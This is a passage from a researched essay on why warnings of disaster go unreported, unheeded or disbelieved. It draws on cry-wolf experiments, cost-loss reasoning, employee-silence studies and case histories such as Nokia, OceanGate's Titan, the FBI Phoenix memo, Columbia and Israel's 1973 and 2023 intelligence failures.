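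Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different places. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Some had a computer adviser, and they followed its advice less often when 68 percent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64 percent were. The effect was moderate, and according to Lim and colleagues, lowering the share of false alarms in the same study did not significantly improve compliance.

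*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) reports a larger test, with 2,000 British residents. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants saw a forecast and said how much of a 500-point budget they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, one group had accurate forecasts and another had forecasts that raised a false alarm almost half the time. In the tenth, both groups had accurate forecasts, and after a warning the group that had seen the false alarms offered 305 points on average, compared with 330 for the other group. The false alarms did reduce trust, but only slightly, and the probability stated in the forecast mattered more than the history of errors.

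The evidence suggests that the cry-wolf effect is modest, so managers have little reason to suppress a warning that comfortably passes the expected-loss rule. But this evidence comes from the public and paid volunteers. The effect could be larger inside an organization, because a director who hears from the same engineer every month probably keeps better track of false alarms than a homeowner does.

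Explaining a false alarm seems to help. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reports that false alarms generally do not weaken people's response if they understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also advises agencies to be open about their errors, but notes that people become less likely to act on hazards with many false alarms. In Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. Those alarms had no basis that anyone could explain, whereas an engineer who reports cloudy water can explain the reason for the warning.

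Roulston and Smith worked out what a forecaster should do if false alarms make people less likely to respond. In the simplest version of their model, the forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss, and the share of people who respond equals the cut-off for issuing a warning. A cut-off of 10 percent gets a response from only 10 percent of people, while a cut-off of 90 percent gets a response from 90 percent but leaves most of the harm without a warning. If the cut-off is w, the loss that warnings prevent is proportional to w × (1 − w²), which is greatest when w is about 58 percent. Britain's weather service used a cut-off of 60 percent for early warnings of severe weather, far above what the plain rule would suggest.

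An engineer who copied this would keep quiet about a 20 percent chance of disaster to be believed later. Roulston and Smith prefer to report the probability and let the listener apply the rule. The director, who knows the costs, then decides when to act, and the engineer has no reason to distort the estimate. Reviewing earlier experiments in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, Bolton and Katok (2018) say that people decide better with probabilities, though not as well as they could.

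People who state a probability with their warning can still be blamed unfairly. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, although a 5 percent warning should turn out to be a false alarm 19 times in 20. A single outcome cannot show whether such a warning was accurate, but an organization that records the stated probabilities can check many warnings together. About 5 of every 100 warnings given at 5 percent should come true.

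### When nobody knows the probability

The most serious objection to the rule is that p is often unknowable, so the rule can turn a bad guess into a confident decision. The dam company can estimate p from past failures, but nobody can do that for a harm that has never happened. Roulston and Smith concede that their boy would act the same way whether or not his estimate was reliable, as long as he believed it.

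At the dam, the director needs to know only whether p is above the break-even chance of 1.25 percent, which is easier than estimating p exactly. Two experts who put p at 3 and 30 percent disagree by a factor of ten, but both estimates justify lowering the reservoir. If the evidence comes with a confidence interval, as it does in some AI evaluations, the director can check whether the whole interval lies on one side of the break-even chance.

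A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. An activity with a 1.25 percent chance of disaster each time has a 53 percent chance of going well 50 times in a row. Managers who point to 50 successes have not shown that the risk is below break-even.

For very large losses, however, the break-even chance is so low that no one can tell whether p is above or below it. With a loss of $1 trillion and the other figures unchanged, it is about 1 in 80,000. Experts cannot reliably distinguish a chance of 1 in 50,000 from 1 in 500,000 for something unprecedented, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Requiring proof of danger would nearly always let the activity continue, while requiring proof of safety would nearly always stop it. The rule does not determine which proof to require, but it does show how much a mistake in each direction would cost.

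Decision-makers can often avoid the choice by taking a cheaper step first. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker can set several cut-offs, each triggering a stronger response than the last. Suppose a $500,000 survey could show for certain whether a dam was failing, and there was time to do it. Surveying every dam with a warning and lowering only the failing reservoirs would cost about $1.3 million per warning, compared with $10 million for lowering the reservoir after every warning. Whether to act immediately, without a survey, would then depend on how fast the dam might fail.

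### Many warnings at once

Another objection is that leaders may not be able to afford to act on every warning that passes the rule, even if each looks cheap on its own. A director with 40 such warnings, at $10 million each, would need $400 million and may have $100 million. The rule still works if C includes what the money could have done elsewhere. In practice, the director can rank the warnings by p × L × r / C, the expected saving per dollar, and act on them in order until the money runs out. The dam warning scores 6.7, and it should wait if ten others score higher, because they would use up the budget. The same method works for engineers' time, which is often scarcer than money.

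Ranking works only if the estimates are comparable. If some departments exaggerate to get attention, the honest ones get less of it and have a reason to exaggerate too. Several warnings may also rest on the same faulty instrument, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

Judging warnings one at a time can also make a leader act too little. Suppose engineers have 30 separate concerns about a launch, each with a 0.5 percent chance of destroying the vehicle. If the loss is $1 billion, r is 0.8 and a delay costs $10 million, each concern falls below the break-even chance of 1.25 percent, and a manager who considers them one at a time will dismiss them all. If the concerns are independent, the chance that at least one destroys the vehicle is 14 percent. A single delay that gave the engineers time to fix all 30 would save about $112 million in expected losses.

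## Getting a warning reported and carried to someone who can act

A director can weigh a warning only after hearing it. The engineer at the dam might never mention the cloudy water, or she might report it to a supervisor who takes it no further. Fear explains much of this, but some people keep quiet because they are unsure what they have seen, and some reports get lost in offices where nobody is afraid.

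### Why employees stay silent

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time business students who worked full time in fields such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. They asked interviewees whether they had ever felt unable to raise a concern with a superior, what it was about and what had stopped them. Thirty-four remembered at least one such occasion. Fourteen had kept quiet about how their organization worked or performed, the kind of concern most like a warning. "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything," said a man at a nonprofit, referring to its project directors.

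The interviewees feared several consequences, and many mentioned more than one.

| Reason for staying silent | Interviewees who gave it (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 12 |
| It would damage relationships they relied on | 11 |
| It would make no difference | 10 |
| They might lose their job or a promotion | 9 |
| It would hurt or embarrass someone else | 8 |

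Thirteen also mentioned their own inexperience or low rank, and 12 said their organization was closed to criticism from below.

Retaliation ranks fourth on this list, behind the fear of a bad reputation. Milliken and colleagues argue that a label such as "troublemaker" harms a person even if no manager acts against them. Coworkers trust them less, leave them out of discussions and cooperate grudgingly, so their work gets worse and eventually their career suffers. A rule against firing people who report problems would not prevent any of this.

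Silence also spreads among employees. Twenty-six of the 34 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet by watching how managers treated others. The head of a company like this could be unaware of a problem that a whole department knows about.

The interviewees were volunteers from four classes at one university, and they knew the study was about speaking up. Many of their concerns were about incompetent colleagues or unfair pay, not danger. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why people keep quiet than of how often they do.

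Research on the subject has grown quickly since then. The Field Guide's *Employee Voice and Silence* summarizes a 2022 review by Elizabeth Morrison, one of the three interviewers, who found 158 papers in leading journals from 2014 to 2021. Morrison counts only informal communication that employees choose to direct upward to improve something, which excludes reports to outsiders. Most of this literature is therefore about everyday suggestions and complaints, and only some of it applies to warnings of disaster. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which Morrison and two colleagues found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. That fits the accounts of the interviewees who blamed their low rank.

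All of these explanations assume that the employee has recognized a problem and is deciding whether to mention it. In *Unnoticed Problems and Overlooked Opportunities*, Park, Tangirala and colleagues (2024) found that employees can fail to notice problems in their own work when they face ambiguous threats, meaning complex and unprecedented dangers that are hard to predict. The evidence came from workplace surveys and experiments with analyses fixed in advance. The effect was stronger among people with a capable and caring manager, apparently because they relied on the manager to deal with the threat.

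In experiments with 1,193 employees, the more ambiguous a threat was, the less likely employees were to report it, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Employees often stay silent on ambiguous threats*, a trade summary of this work. A survey of 436 oil and gas workers found that vague signs, such as unusual vibrations, often went unreported. Park also conducted interviews, and Georgia Tech's *Hyunsun Park's Research Discovers That a Preoccupation With Failure Empowers Employee Voice* quotes someone who had noticed odd readings but wasn't sure they were serious: "I didn't want to raise a false alarm, so I stayed quiet."

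That employee decided alone how much evidence was enough, but the person reading an instrument often doesn't know how large the loss could be or what the drawbacks of acting are. Reporting the reading with a rough probability would have left the decision to the manager.

Research on fear and on attention leads to different advice about trust. If fear keeps employees silent, we would expect them to report more to a manager they trust. But Park and colleagues found that trust can also make people less watchful, so a well-liked manager who hears of no problems has less reason to be reassured than it seems. Park and Tangirala (2025), in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem*, recommend training employees to recognize threats and encouraging them to challenge their leaders. A friendly manager would still need to ask for specific observations, because being approachable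 doesn't help when employees haven't noticed a problem.

### Fear and softened reports at Nokia

Many employees understate the problems they report. Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, then lost the market to the iPhone and Android phones. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) investigated why Nokia lost it, using 76 interviews with the company's executives, middle managers and engineers and with outside experts.

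Nokia's executives had good warning of the competition. They knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive forwarded a market review that named the lack of touch screens as the company's biggest weakness, with a request for action. One executive called the news that the iPhone would run Apple's own operating system "a bombshell." The executives also knew privately that Symbian, the operating system on most of Nokia's smartphones, was inferior, but they did not know how slowly their own engineers were improving it.

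The executives were afraid of competitors and of shareholders who expected good quarterly results, so they demanded new phones faster. The middle managers who had to deliver them were mostly afraid of the executives. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues, and a senior executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. One manager realized in a meeting that the deadline for a critical part of a product was wildly optimistic. The manager's heart raced at the thought of objecting, and they said nothing.

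Employees softened or hid bad news before it reached executives. One supervisor told a manager to move the points on a chart to the right before it went to higher executives. A software unit that expected to miss its deadline waited for another unit to admit a delay first, so that it could quietly take six more weeks. Executives encouraged this without meaning to. When one software manager kept saying that the number of phones they wanted was impossible, they cut the manager's responsibilities and listened to people who promised to deliver.

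As a result, phones came out one or two years late, but according to one executive, they were always described as a month or two away. Executives therefore never began improvements that would have taken six months, because these seemed certain to delay a phone they thought was nearly ready. A gap like this can arise without anyone telling an outrageous lie. If each of three levels of management halves a 12-month delay, the executives hear that the phone is six weeks late. Nokia's top team included no software engineers, so its members could not judge progress by trying out a prototype.

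Vuori and Huy did their interviews after Nokia had failed, and middle managers may prefer to remember being frightened rather than being wrong. Many of them had thought the iPhone was a poor product because it lacked a fast 3G connection. To limit this problem, the researchers asked about specific events, compared accounts of the same event from different levels, and checked them against documents, including a 2007 consultant's report that had already noted a lack of courage at Nokia. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 former Nokia managers and especially invited disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the findings, though it is hard to interpret the lack of reply from the other 294.

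It is less clear that fear was the main cause. Teams that promised early delivery got staff and money, while teams that admitted problems worried that executives would cancel their projects, so even a fearless manager would have had reason to exaggerate. When Vuori and Huy asked about this, one manager compared reporting a delay to going to the dentist, which people postpone even though they know waiting makes it worse. That sounds more like fear than calculation, but both probably played a part. Courage was not enough either. One software leader, who had earned millions of euros at Nokia and no longer depended on the job, confronted the executives, and they sidelined him.

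Risto Siilasmaa, who became Nokia's chairman in 2012, tried to change this. By his own account, he set ground rules for discussions between the board and executives, including that bad news is good news and that no news is bad news. He also asked executives for several alternative plans, which gave them an accepted way to describe outcomes they did not want. In *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making*, Vuori and Huy (2022) examined two periods of crisis at Nokia between 2007 and 2013. They found that groups with power over the executives, such as a board, helped them contain their first reactions and examine the data. The executives eventually accepted options they had initially disdained, and Nokia moved from phones to network equipment.

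This suggests that a board can make it easier for executives to discuss bad news, but it doesn't show that engineers several levels down became more candid. By then Nokia had also stopped developing its own phone software, which was what middle managers had misled the executives about. And as with the prevented attacks that Dahl studied, the improvement followed a disaster that nobody at the company could deny.

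### The dismissal at OceanGate

Managers can silence a whole staff by punishing one person. OceanGate built the submersible Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 meters down. Its hull was a carbon-fiber cylinder glued to titanium ends, and no outside body had certified it. In January 2018 the director of marine operations, David Lochridge, gave the chief executive a written report on the hull's safety problems, and the company dismissed him within days.

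The next month Lochridge filed a complaint with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), alleging that OceanGate had dismissed him for raising concerns about how it planned to develop and test the hull. CBS News reports that OceanGate responded by suing him, saying he had broken a confidentiality agreement. He later dropped the complaint and settled with the company.

OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded on June 18, 2023, killing all five people aboard, including the company's chief executive, who was piloting it. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), one of the primary causes was that OceanGate used firings of senior staff, and the threat of more, to deter employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. The investigators also found that by 2023 the company had no experienced employees on its Titan operation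 and no outside reviewers. That left the chief executive free to ignore inspections and data from the hull.

Lochridge was writing about Titan's first hull, which OceanGate took out of service in 2019 after it was damaged. The hull that imploded was its replacement, so he had not exactly predicted the accident. But he had complained about inadequate testing, and the investigators found the same fault with the second hull. OceanGate had never properly analyzed how many dives it could survive. The U.S. Coast Guard's summary of the findings, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), adds that monitoring data from the 2022 expedition should have prompted action, but that the company took none.

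Lochridge's report reached the one person who could act on it, and that person rejected it. Firing Lochridge probably did more harm by discouraging later reports, since any employee who noticed something wrong with the second hull knew what had happened to him. The size of this effect is unknown because investigators cannot count warnings that nobody gave.

The Coast Guard found that OSHA did not investigate the complaint promptly and that the two agencies coordinated poorly. Its investigators thought that early intervention might have led OceanGate to seek regulatory approval or give up its Titanic expeditions. Their 17 recommendations include a new agreement between the agencies on how to investigate such complaints.

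### Reports that stopped at a desk

Kenneth Williams, an FBI counterterrorism agent in Phoenix, Arizona, was not punished for reporting a warning, but it still failed to reach the people who could act on it. On July 10, 2001, he sent a memo to FBI headquarters and the bureau's New York office. He had noticed that an unusual number of people of interest to investigators were attending aviation schools in Arizona, and he raised the possibility that Osama bin Laden was sending students to aviation schools across the United States. He recommended that the FBI list the schools and contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies, and seek access to visa information about the schools' applicants.

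The addressees included the managers of the headquarters units responsible for bin Laden and for radical fundamentalism. None of them saw the memo before September 11, according to the commission that later investigated the attacks. A congressional inquiry found that the memo went as a routine task to an analyst in the radical fundamentalism unit, who consulted a colleague in the bin Laden unit. They discussed whether a survey of foreign students would amount to racial profiling, and considered passing the memo to a long-term analysis unit but decided against it. On August 7 they closed the task with a note that they would return to it, but they had not done so by September 11. Agents in New York also received the memo and took no action.

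Williams had marked the memo as routine. It went no further than two people who could close the task but could not order a national check of flight schools. Nobody told them to take such a proposal to a manager, and once they had closed the task, no manager had any reason to look for the proposal.

Williams's memo may not have been an accurate warning, because it described a possibility and did not clearly forecast the attack. He later told investigators that he had been thinking of bombs on aircraft, not of hijackers who could fly. The commission did not believe that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot. It did think the memo might have led the FBI to take more seriously the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom agents in Minnesota arrested that August.

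When the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit, but the request was stopped higher up at NASA.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the request took three routes. The head of the group that analyzed launch film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida, and a manager at a contractor asked Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston. Hale and Austin both made informal inquiries with the Defense Department. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager in his own engineering department.

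On January 22 Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, learned of the inquiries. She asked several managers, but not the engineers assessing the damage, whether anyone had a formal requirement for the photographs. None of the managers knew of one, so she had the inquiries stopped. Rocha's request had gone through the engineering department instead of the mission's own chain, and the shuttle's managers took it as something engineers would like to have, not something the flight needed. When Rocha learned of the refusal, he wrote an email calling it "bordering on irresponsible," showed it to a colleague and never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads.

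Managers also wanted the engineers to prove that the photographs were necessary, but the engineers needed the photographs to show how bad the damage was. They did their analysis without the photographs and reported considerable uncertainty. A manager then summarized the result for Ham's team in a brief statement that the foam posed no danger to the flight. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

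The engineers were asking for a check that would take little effort, like a survey of a dam that might be unsafe. Their request, like Williams's memo, was not quite a warning, because they did not claim that the shuttle would probably be lost. The photographs might have mattered a great deal, because the board concluded that if NASA had learned of the damage early in the flight, it might have been able to send another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew, though at considerable risk.

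### Protection, anonymity and other routes to the top

Organizations usually respond to cases like these by forbidding retaliation, offering a way to report anonymously, or giving staff direct access to senior leaders. Each measure addresses only some of the reasons people stay silent.

Protection from retaliation would have mattered most at OceanGate, where the threat was dismissal. But a right to complain afterward is weak protection if the agency responsible takes too long. Lochridge used that right and still had to defend himself against a lawsuit. A ruling in his favor years later would have taught little to his colleagues, who could see at once that he had gone. Legal protection also matters less to people who mainly fear a bad reputation or a wasted effort. Among Milliken and colleagues' interviewees, they outnumbered those who feared for their jobs or promotions. Legal protection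 could not have helped Williams, because nobody had threatened him. It is still worth having because without it the most outspoken people may be the first to leave, and California has extended it to some employees of AI companies.

Anonymous reporting protects a person's reputation as well as their job. Its main weakness is that a specific warning often identifies its author. If only three people know the condition of a hull, a detailed report about it is soon traced to its author, and a vaguer one is easier to dismiss. The recipient may also be unable to ask follow-up questions. Employees have to believe the system is anonymous, too. Vuori and Huy's interviewees kept their true feelings out of emails because they suspected Nokia was monitoring them.

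The largest study of internal reporting systems is encouraging but indirect. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed more than 1.2 million reports from employees of 936 companies listed on American stock exchanges. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines and reporting websites for other firms. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements over the following three years.

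Stubben and Welch conclude that a high number of internal complaints is more often a sign that employees trust the system and that managers learn of problems in time to fix them than a sign that the company is badly run. If they are right, managers should be worried when a hotline receives no calls.

Their comparison does not prove that reporting prevents harm. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue, in which case adding a hotline to a badly run company would achieve little. All the companies in the data already had a reporting system, so the study measures how much employees used it, not what happens when a company installs one. Lawsuits are also a poor stand-in for disasters. Most hotline reports concern how people treat each other at work, and a company could handle those well while ignoring its engineers' warnings.

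A direct line to the top removes the people in between, who may soften a report or close it. But access alone is not enough. Nokia's software managers already met with the executives, and they told the executives what they wanted to hear. Rocha could have emailed Ham, but the custom of not going over a manager's head was stronger than any rule that allowed it. Leaders would have to ask for such messages and visibly thank the people who sent them. Volume would also be a problem. If every FBI agent could write to the director, the director would need analysts to sort the messages, and they could close one as easily as Williams's was closed.

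An easier change would be to limit who may close a warning. If the FBI had let only managers close proposals like Williams's, and required them to tell him why, his memo would have reached someone with more authority and he would have had a chance to object. Employees who get an answer, even a refusal with reasons, have less cause to think that reporting is pointless, which was one of the most common reasons for not speaking up in the 2003 interviews.

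A second route also helps if it is independent of the first. If a warning has to pass three managers, each of whom passes on 80 percent of the warnings they receive, it reaches the top about 51 percent of the time. With a second, separate chain of three such managers, at least one copy gets through about 76 percent of the time. Columbia's engineers had three routes, but two led to inquiries that Ham could stop with a few phone calls, and the third, Rocha's, never got past the engineering department. For another route to add much, it has to end with someone the people on the first route cannot overrule, such as a safety official who can order the photographs.

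## Getting a warning believed

A warning can reach the right person and still fail because that person already has an explanation for the evidence. The officer who took the Oahu radar report in 1941 was expecting American bombers. Israel's intelligence services made a similar mistake on a larger scale in 1973 and again in 2023, despite having good information both times.

### How an assumption absorbs contrary evidence

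People in charge usually have an opinion before they weigh a warning, and they would do badly without one, because most dams hold and most military exercises are only exercises. The trouble starts when they can use that opinion to explain whatever evidence turns up.

Suppose analysts think there is a 2 percent chance that a neighboring country is preparing to attack. Over a week they receive four signs, such as troop movements and canceled leave, each three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Any one sign raises the chance to about 6 percent, and the analysts can reasonably attribute it to an exercise. All four together raise it to about 62 percent. But analysts who explain away each sign before looking at the next go back to 2 percent every time, so their estimate never rises above about 6 percent.

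Analysts can even become more confident after seeing a warning sign. Once they attribute the sign to an exercise, they file it as another case of activity that led to nothing. The next analyst to see troop movements finds a list of harmless precedents, some of which nobody ever checked.

The 62 percent figure depends on the four signs being independent. If any large exercise would produce all four, together they are little more evidence than one alone, and the chance of an attack stays near 6 percent. So "it's only an exercise" can be a good answer. To check, analysts have to look for something that an attack would produce and an exercise would not.

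### The October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on October 6, 1973, Yom Kippur. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, found that Israel's commanders and ministers had not expected a full-scale war until early that morning. It traced the mistake largely to an assumption, known as "the conception," that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze its air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Egypt did not have the aircraft, so both fronts looked safe. The commission found that this reasoning was out of date by the time of the war.

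Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, had also assured the army that he could warn of an all-out attack early enough for an orderly call-up of the reserves. Commanders relied on this assurance in their defense plans and prepared no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The commission found that Zeira had no grounds for the assurance.

Zeira's judgment had recently looked good. In the spring of 1973, when there were signs that Egypt was about to attack, Zeira thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness and mobilized some forces at considerable expense. No war came, so by October people who compared the two men had a fresh example in which Zeira had been right and Elazar had wasted money. The quiet summer was weaker evidence for the conception than it seemed, because a country planning a war may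 mass its troops several times before it uses them.

In the days before the attack, military intelligence received numerous reports warning of war, and the enemy had more forces at the front than ever before. Zeira's research department explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years. Egypt had designed the exercise as cover and kept the planned attack secret from nearly everyone taking part. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, at least 93 percent of Egypt's officers did not know on October 4 that their country was about to attack, so an Israeli agent who questioned almost any of them would have heard about an exercise.

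The assumption also limited what Zeira looked for. The Agranat Commission criticized him for not using further measures at his disposal that might have produced important information. He had little reason to use them because he thought an attack unlikely, and without that information he was less likely to change his mind. His officers began to lose confidence on Friday, October 5, but their summary still put the probability of war at "low" and even "lower than low." At about 4:30 the next morning, based on new intelligence, Zeira announced that war would begin at 6 p.m., four hours later than it actually did.

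The commission called for the removal of Zeira and Elazar, and Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* lists three more intelligence officers it wanted removed. It held that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week, because the enemy's forces were ready to fight and his were not, and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. This criticism holds whether or not anyone should have predicted the attack. The expected-loss rule supports it, since a small chance of a war on two fronts can justify an expensive precaution. But ministers could not do that calculation with a probability given only as "low".

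Hindsight bias may have made the warning reports stand out more to the commission than they had to Zeira. It does not undermine the commission's criticisms of his assurance and of the missing defense plan, because giving that assurance and having no plan were unsound whether or not Egypt attacked.

The commission also found that the army's intelligence branch was the only body in Israel that evaluated intelligence, so the prime minister and the cabinet received a single assessment. Opinion inside the branch was more divided than they knew. Uri Bar-Joseph, a leading scholar of the war, told Milshtein (2026) in *50 years and one day* that many people in military intelligence had warned of the danger and Zeira had ignored them.

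### The captured plan

After 1973 Israel gave its other two intelligence agencies a larger part in assessing threats, so that it would not rely on the army alone. By 2023 all three agreed that Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, was deterred and wanted calm. They could cite the fact that Hamas had stayed out of Israel's clashes with a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023. A group that no longer wanted war would stay out, but so would one that was saving its strength. Hamas had also stayed out of fighting in 2019 and then gone to war in 2021.

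On October 7, 2023, thousands of attackers from Gaza broke through the border, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had possessed a version of the attack plan since 2018, and in the spring of 2022 it obtained a more detailed one, which it called "Jericho Wall." According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it was a guide for building up Hamas's forces, not an attack Hamas was about to launch. The plan went well beyond the worst case that the army's Southern Command had prepared for, which involved several dozen attackers. In November 2022, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages devoted one page to a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid."

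V., a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's electronic eavesdropping unit, thought otherwise. She had followed Hamas drills and heard fighters talk about killing everyone in certain villages. In July 2023 she warned the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. The division's intelligence officer told her this was a "completely imaginary scenario," according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. She wrote again in late September, and he put off the discussion until after the Sukkot holiday, but Hamas attacked as the holiday ended.

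The Jerusalem Post's report on the army's inquiry into its intelligence work gives several reasons why officers discounted her, none of them about the drills themselves. She had been warning of an invasion since 2022, but none had come, and she could not say when one would. She also held a low rank, had done the research on her own initiative, and belonged to a unit that collected intelligence, while another department was responsible for interpreting it.

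Unit 8200 had also warned of possible danger in April 2023. When Hamas did not attack, the army treated the warning as a false alarm that had wasted resources. From documents and prisoners captured during the war, the army later learned that Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. So the April 2023 warning may well have been accurate, and the army took the wrong lesson from it.

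### The SIM cards and the night before the attack

From the evening of October 5, 2023, 45 SIM cards in Gaza gradually became active. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, later published the findings of its own inquiry. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that agents had dismissed the activations because a similar number of cards had come on in the same period a year earlier. Those earlier activations may have been part of preparations for the same attack, because Hamas nearly invaded in October 2022. The agents knew only that no attack had followed, so the comparison would have seemed a sensible use of a base rate.

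The army's inquiry into that night counted five warning signs, including the SIM cards and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, officers had a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. Hamas had organized riots at the border fence on Fridays all summer, but Friday, October 6 was quiet, which reassured people too. Senior commanders, who also feared that a visible alert would reveal Israel's sources to Hamas, decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, and 157 of them died the next day.

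Foreseeing the mistake did not prevent it. In July 2022, as head of operations, Yaron Finkelman concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it passed off its preparations as a drill or if Israel took them as a sign that Hamas feared an Israeli strike. He ordered preparations for war based on the captured plan, but nobody carried them out. By October 2023 he was head of Southern Command, and in a phone discussion at 3 a.m. on the day of the attack he gave the same two explanations for Hamas's activity, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*.

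Hanan Gefen, a former commander of Unit 8200, told Lappin in *'There was no focal point on Oct. 7'* that reports had come in separately and nobody had put them together. Officers looked at the night's reports without those of the previous days. The inquiry also concluded that an alert would probably have gone out if one authority had seen everything. These accounts fit the example of the four signs, none of which is alarming on its own.

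The inquiries, and testimony to a later outside review, show that much of the information never reached the people who could have acted on it.

| Information | Who had it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 version of the plan | Intelligence officials and, reportedly, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu | Some senior officers who reviewed the later version |
| The detailed version of 2022 | Finkelman and other senior officers | Herzi Halevi, chief of staff from January 2023, by his own account |
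| V.'s warnings | The Gaza Division's intelligence officer and some other intelligence officers | The head of military intelligence, until October 3 at the earliest, and then only in vague form |
| The signs on the night of October 6 | Halevi and Finkelman, who discussed them | The air force commander and the soldiers on the border |

At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet alerted other security bodies, including the prime minister's National Security Council, that Hamas was activating phone networks. Nobody woke the prime minister. V.'s warning stopped much lower down, with an officer who did not believe it, and so never reached the chief of staff. Improving the route would have made little difference as long as that officer controlled it.

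How much Israel knew is still disputed. One of the army's inquiries found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack beforehand, "not even at the lowest intelligence level." But *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defense research institute, finds that many junior analysts and border sentries raised the alarm and that their superiors ignored them. It quotes an email in which V. compared her message to a trumpet call and wrote that "the hour is ripe to warn the nation."

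The two findings conflict less if the army meant the date of the attack, which V. never gave. According to the Jerusalem Post, she did not press the matter as an emergency in September and agreed to keep discussing it. But she warned of a specific harm, based on a captured plan and on drills that matched it. Even without a date, her warning justified more soldiers at the border or a serious search for evidence that she was wrong.

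The record remains incomplete. The army and the Shin Bet investigated themselves, and the outside review, led by the retired general Roni Numa, covers only the military's handling of the plan. In July 2026 Numa said that investigators were "beginning to understand" why the army had misread plans "placed at our doorstep" (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). That November parliament took the first step toward a five-member state commission, which would have to give an interim report within a year (CNA, *Israeli lawmakers advance Oct 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*, 2026).

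### Betts's argument that such failures are inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganization could prevent disasters like these. He gave several reasons, and the Israeli cases support some of them better than others.

One premise is that the evidence before an attack is ambiguous, because attackers hide their intentions and many of their preparations look routine. Dahl's work on prevented attacks suggests that this is not always so, since investigators sometimes obtain precise information about a particular plot and use it. But better collection can reduce this ambiguity, not remove it. Only a few people in Hamas knew the exact time of its attack, and most of its fighters learned of it a couple of hours beforehand.

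Betts's next premise is that ambiguous evidence leaves judgment ambivalent. Honest analysts hedge, and busy readers can find support in a hedged report for whatever they already think. At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet wrote that the signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity," two hours after it had assessed that Hamas did not want to escalate. Analysts can't remove the doubt, but they can make it harder to read "could" as "probably won't" by giving a probability and naming in advance the observation that would change their minds.

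The strongest support for a third premise, that reforms decay, comes from Israel. For fifty years the army trained its analysts on the mistakes of 1973. Milshtein recalls that senior officials marked the war's fiftieth anniversary, shortly before October 7, with assurances that intelligence work had fundamentally changed. An organization could try to prevent this decay by testing its warning system every year with a staged case. Betts might answer that staged tests also become routine, and nobody has shown that they don't.

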